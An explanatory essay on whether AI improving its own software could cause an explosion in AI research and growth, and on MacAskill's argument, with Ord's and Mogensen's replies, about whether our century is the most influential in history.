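Algorithms that work only at large scale pose a related problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new methods always require larger models, progress will slow when compute stops growing, however good the researchers are. But developers may have found such methods because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that work with that amount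 of compute.

Time is a separate limit. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, progress can't reach infinity in finite time unless the interval between AI generations shrinks towards zero. The largest training runs now take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one, but it isn't clear how much they can improve it this way.

A delay of this kind prevents infinite growth, but growth can still be fast. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. If the delay is three months and r is 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software 10 times as good as at the start would be 100 times as good after 6.4 months and 10,000 times as good after another 6.4. That is far faster than exponential growth, so delays are a much weaker argument against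 a large acceleration than against literally infinite growth.

### From faster AI research to faster growth

An explosion in AI research wouldn't necessarily speed up the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most goods and services. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for AI to keep improving itself, so AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at nursing, management or construction.

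So far, AI has had little effect on most companies. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are weak evidence about AI that could do a researcher's whole job, since nobody has used such a system yet.

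AI could also change which research people do. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, companies choose between safe, small improvements and risky, large ones. AI makes the large ones easier, but it also helps rivals replace a successful product sooner, which reduces the reward for taking the risk. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may turn back to small improvements, and in some simulations knowledge then grows more slowly. This result is theoretical, but there is a similar worry about science. One study found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by about 5%. The difference in the number of papers may partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI.

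Faster AI research could still affect growth by increasing revenue. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on construction, but it eases the shortage of compute. Construction also faces local political opposition, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

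Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology in general much, because people would still have to run physical experiments, set up supply chains and obtain permits. Explosive growth in world output is therefore a considerably stronger claim than an explosion in AI research, and most of the recent evidence concerns the claim about AI research.

### How soon anyone could tell

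A research explosion would show up late, if at all, in output statistics, including Nordhaus's tests, so it makes sense to watch the research itself. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress.

In their model, improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the software better by the same fraction h. If progress is steady, the average wait between improvements never changes. If it is accelerating, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next. The observer records n waits and then decides which case it is. To keep the chance of error at α in either case, the observer needs roughly

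n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

Here ε is λ − β, and z depends on the accepted chance of error. If that chance is 5%, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. If each improvement is 10% and ε is 0.39, the average from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, then ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372. Raising ℓ to the power −2/3 gives 8.98, so the observer needs 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, or about 29, improvements.

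It takes so many improvements because the average wait shrinks by only 3.6% each time, while individual waits vary by about as much as their average. By the 29th improvement, the software is about 16 times as good as at the start, and improvements are arriving three times as often. About a third of the expected time to infinity remains. If software quality starts out doubling every 4.5 months, roughly 11 of the expected 17 months have passed.

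Larger improvements leave even less time. If each one doubles the quality of the software, the formula gives eight improvements, with about 12% of the expected time left, though the formula is less accurate for improvements that large.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation assumes that r is above one, that nothing else gets in the way and that improvements arrive independently. It also assumes an observer who sees every improvement when it happens and knows both the original rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. If the original rate were unknown, Li and colleagues think the observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or 46 in this example, but they haven't proved it. If the strength of the acceleration were unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number would be enough.

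Observers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement to AI software. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Most improvements to AI software are harder to check than a proof, and companies keep many of them secret.

People inside the companies, however, know not only when improvements arrive but also how much research AI is doing and how much faster experiments are going. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, although it is one of the main factors in how much each new model adds to research.

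## MacAskill's argument that our time is unlikely to be the most influential

If AI transformed the world within a few decades, this century would be a strong candidate for the most important in history. The philosopher William MacAskill gave a general reason to distrust arguments for such conclusions. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an online post, he pointed out that civilisation may last for an enormous number of centuries and only one can be the most influential, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that one were ours. He developed the argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), whose title comes from a remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit. MacAskill now thinks AI could make the next few years unusually important, but his argument about probabilities still needs an answer.

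### What "influential" means

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He chose this definition to help determine whether altruists should give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. People who care mainly about the distant future should therefore spend now only if their opportunities are much better than later ones.

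Influence in MacAskill's sense differs from importance in the usual sense. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so one person might have been able to change more. Influence also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential.

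MacAskill discusses two views on which the present could be the most influential time ever. On the "time of perils" view, new weapons make human extinction unusually likely until people become wiser or settle other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, whoever controls the first superintelligent AI, or the AI itself, will fix civilisation's values permanently.

### The Bayesian calculation

In his 2019 post, MacAskill assumes that civilisation could last at most a trillion years and has a 0.01% chance of doing so. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is one in a million. Considering only the first tenth of those centuries raises it to one in 100,000.

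Evidence changes this starting chance, or prior, according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose our century shows evidence that is 1,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in any other. The chance that ours is the most influential then rises from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. It stays this low because many other centuries would show the same evidence. If the most influential century is certain to show it, each of the others has a 0.1% chance of doing so, which means about 1,000 of a million centuries would show it without being the most influential.

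Raising the probability that our time is the most influential from one in a million to 10% would take evidence about 110,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill compares this with a clinical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, which is only about three times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't.

However, strong evidence can be easy to get. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards dealt in that order rightly believes that it occurred. MacAskill answers that some unlikely claims are also "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if our time seems to be the most influential ever, we are most likely judging badly, because it is much easier to see the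 importance of events around us than of events in the distant past or future.

People have often had reason to think their own time was decisive. Li Si, who advised the ruler of Qin before Qin unified China, called the opportunity to do so "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Others might have thought the same at the birth of a major religion, during the Reformation or in the world wars. MacAskill guesses that at least one century in a hundred would have produced such evidence, so the evidence can be at most 100 times more likely in the most influential century than in others. He put the chance that ours is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, but called these numbers "very made-up and very unstable". The later chapter gives no final figure, which *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticises.

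### A prior that favours early times

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that MacAskill's conclusion depends mostly on his choice of prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once. If the risk is 1% in every century, the chance that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth is only 0.37%, because it may already have happened. The prior should therefore be lower for later centuries.

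Nobody knows the true risk per century, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If an event hasn't happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant that gives 1 in 4,000. He also thinks counting people makes more sense than counting centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the variant.

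The table applies Bayes' rule to these priors.

| Prior | How it is chosen | Result if evidence is 100 times likelier | Result if evidence is 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal chance for a million centuries | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Equal chance for the first tenth of them | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Ord's preferred variant, counting centuries | 2.4% | 20% |
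| 1 in 2,000 | Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule, counting people | 84% | 98% |

The results in the last row are too high because they count our early place in history twice. It is part of the evidence that our time is special, but Ord's prior already includes it. Anyone who uses his prior has to leave earliness out of the evidence, which makes the evidence weaker.

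MacAskill replied that Ord was estimating the chance of a lock-in or extinction event this century, which is different from the chance that this century is influential in MacAskill's sense, because such an event could happen when nobody could affect it. He also objected that Laplace's rule would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew billions would follow. The result also depends heavily on when the count begins. The chance is 1 in 52 if the count begins with the first cities, about 50 centuries ago, but 1 in 25,000 if it begins with the genus *Homo*, about 25,000 centuries ago.

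Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent another from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method seemed to make extinction or lock-in within the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. This objection seems right. If the assumption that each of a million centuries is equally likely to be the most influential conflicts with a plausible estimate of the risk from nuclear war or AI, the assumption is the weaker of the two.

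MacAskill and Ord ended up closer to agreement than the table suggests. MacAskill accepted that earlier people should get more weight, but thought Ord's prior declined too fast. Neither showed how fast it should decline, and the choice of rate changes the result more than a hundredfold.

A prior that favours early times may also favour the past over the present. One reader averaged several simple patterns, allowing for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones. The result was a more than 50% chance that the most influential time was in the past, and only a 2% chance that it falls within the next ten centuries.

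### What fast growth can support

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in several ways. Civilisation is young, small and limited to a single planet, so a given amount of money is an unusually large share of all resources, and one person can communicate with almost anyone instantly. He thinks this should greatly raise the chance that our time is highly influential. But people may stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so many later centuries could share these advantages.

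MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his own position. He accepts that today's growth can't last 10,000 years. He also sees that growth might matter because, if the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to come across one when they are inventing things quickly. He says that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

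Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives ours a 0.1% chance. Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose that 80 centuries in a million can grow as fast as ours, the number Karnofsky derived from the atoms in the galaxy. The most influential century then has a 10% chance of growing that fast, compared with 0.008% for a century picked at random. This ratio of 1,250 raises a prior of one in a million to about 1 in 800. Even if the most influential century were certain to be a fast-growing one, the chance for ours would be 1 in 80, because growth doesn't distinguish it from the other 79.

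The growth record therefore directly supports the claim that growth is unusually fast today. It supports the claim that our time is unusually influential only if fast growth brings people to critical technologies. It can't show that our time is the most influential ever, which would require evidence that distinguishes this century from other fast-growing ones, such as evidence that AI is about to automate research. Even a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution might not make our time the most influential, because several more of that size could follow.

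Growth can also reduce influence, because a given sum, adjusted for inflation, is now about one-seventeenth as large a share of the world economy as it was in 1950. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable. In a stable society, people who care about the distant future could find cheap projects that others neglect because the benefits come so late, but fast growth makes it hard to predict which of these will work.

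### Rising influence and Mogensen's reply

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to human survival and thought slavery natural. That person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Even in 1970, people knew much less than we do about the dangers of AI and engineered diseases. If growing knowledge has made people more influential, later generations should be more influential than we are.

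Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher then at the same Oxford institute as MacAskill, criticised both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He first objects to how the prior is calculated. The 2019 post divides one by the expected number of centuries, but the correct method is to average the chances for each possible length of the future. For example, if civilisation is equally likely to last ten more centuries or a million, the expected number is about 500,000, which gives a chance of 1 in 500,000. The correct average is about 1 in 20, because there is a 50% probability of the short future, in which our century has a 1 in 10 chance.

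MacAskill had already corrected the post in March 2020 by restricting his claim to futures in which civilisation lasts a very long time, where the prior is still tiny. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject, because Parfit called our time the hinge of history on the grounds that humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, if we knew we lived at the hinge, we would also know that humanity would survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

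Mogensen is right about the definition, but the higher prior comes mostly from short futures, in which our generation ranks highly because few others follow. It doesn't show that people today can do anything to make the future longer.

In reply to the second argument, MacAskill notes that people can affect only those who come later, so it would be surprising if influence rose over time. He thinks earlier people's advantage is small, since even the first person has only about twice as many people after her as someone born halfway through history. But that comparison counts only the people someone could affect, and leaves out the possibility that early choices shape institutions and values that are hard to change later.

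MacAskill's definition may exclude much of this early influence by counting it as investment. He says that spending time to increase the number of altruists is investment, yet he seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending. If investment means using resources for distant benefits, then everything people do for the distant future is investment, and there is no choice to make between spending and investing.

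Mogensen also points out that a rise in the value of direct spending isn't by itself a reason to save. The value of investing may have risen just as fast, and people deciding now have to compare the current values of the two. This is a serious gap in the second argument, but it doesn't affect the first.

### Observer selection

MacAskill's prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. A random person is more likely to live when the population is large. Living now is therefore less surprising than it would be if every century were equally likely, and living during fast growth is also less surprising if large populations produce more inventions.

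A larger population also gives each person more competition for influence. MacAskill therefore prefers to ask whether people alive today are among the most influential individuals. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a given person has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential.

Self-sampling also leads to the philosophers' "doomsday argument", which is unrelated to von Foerster's equation. A person picked at random is 1,000 times more likely to be among the first 100 billion humans if there will be 200 billion in total than if there will be 200 trillion. Being this early therefore seems to be evidence that humanity will end soon. MacAskill also accepts a second assumption, that our existence is evidence for a larger total population. This cancels the doomsday argument but does not settle who is most influential.

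### How MacAskill's view changed

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He described his earlier scepticism as an "outside view", based on the expectation that broad trends will continue and our time will be ordinary. An "inside view" is based on how particular things work. Since writing the post, he had informally compared the two, and he thought the inside view had led to better predictions about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI.

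This is modest support for trusting forecasts about AI. He kept no formal record, and successes are easier to remember than failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, don't share his views. Even a group that correctly predicts AI progress may be wrong about which century matters most.

His other reasons concern AI directly. Models were doing well on tests of AI research, and like Shulman, he expects unusually large progress towards human-level AI while developers are still scaling up their spending, a period he puts at the next five to ten years. Unlike growth alone, this evidence distinguishes the present from later fast-growing centuries.

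*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade once it can meaningfully replace human researchers. According to their summary, they expect this even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, compute soon stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated the pace by compressing the century since 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project would then have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

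MacAskill's practical advice has changed more clearly than his probabilities. In 2019 he stressed that later people would know more and might make better use of our resources. He and Moorhouse now argue that people can't leave every problem to more capable AI systems, because some problems will arise before those systems exist and some opportunities to act will close early. When he explained his change of view, he didn't withdraw the probability argument or give a new estimate of the chance that our time is the most influential.

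He also still separates how likely a future is from how much people can do about it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note that he and Mia Taylor wrote and describe as rough, argues that people don't clearly have more leverage if advanced AI arrives soon. They use "leverage" to mean the expected effect of a strategy if advanced AI arrives at a given time.
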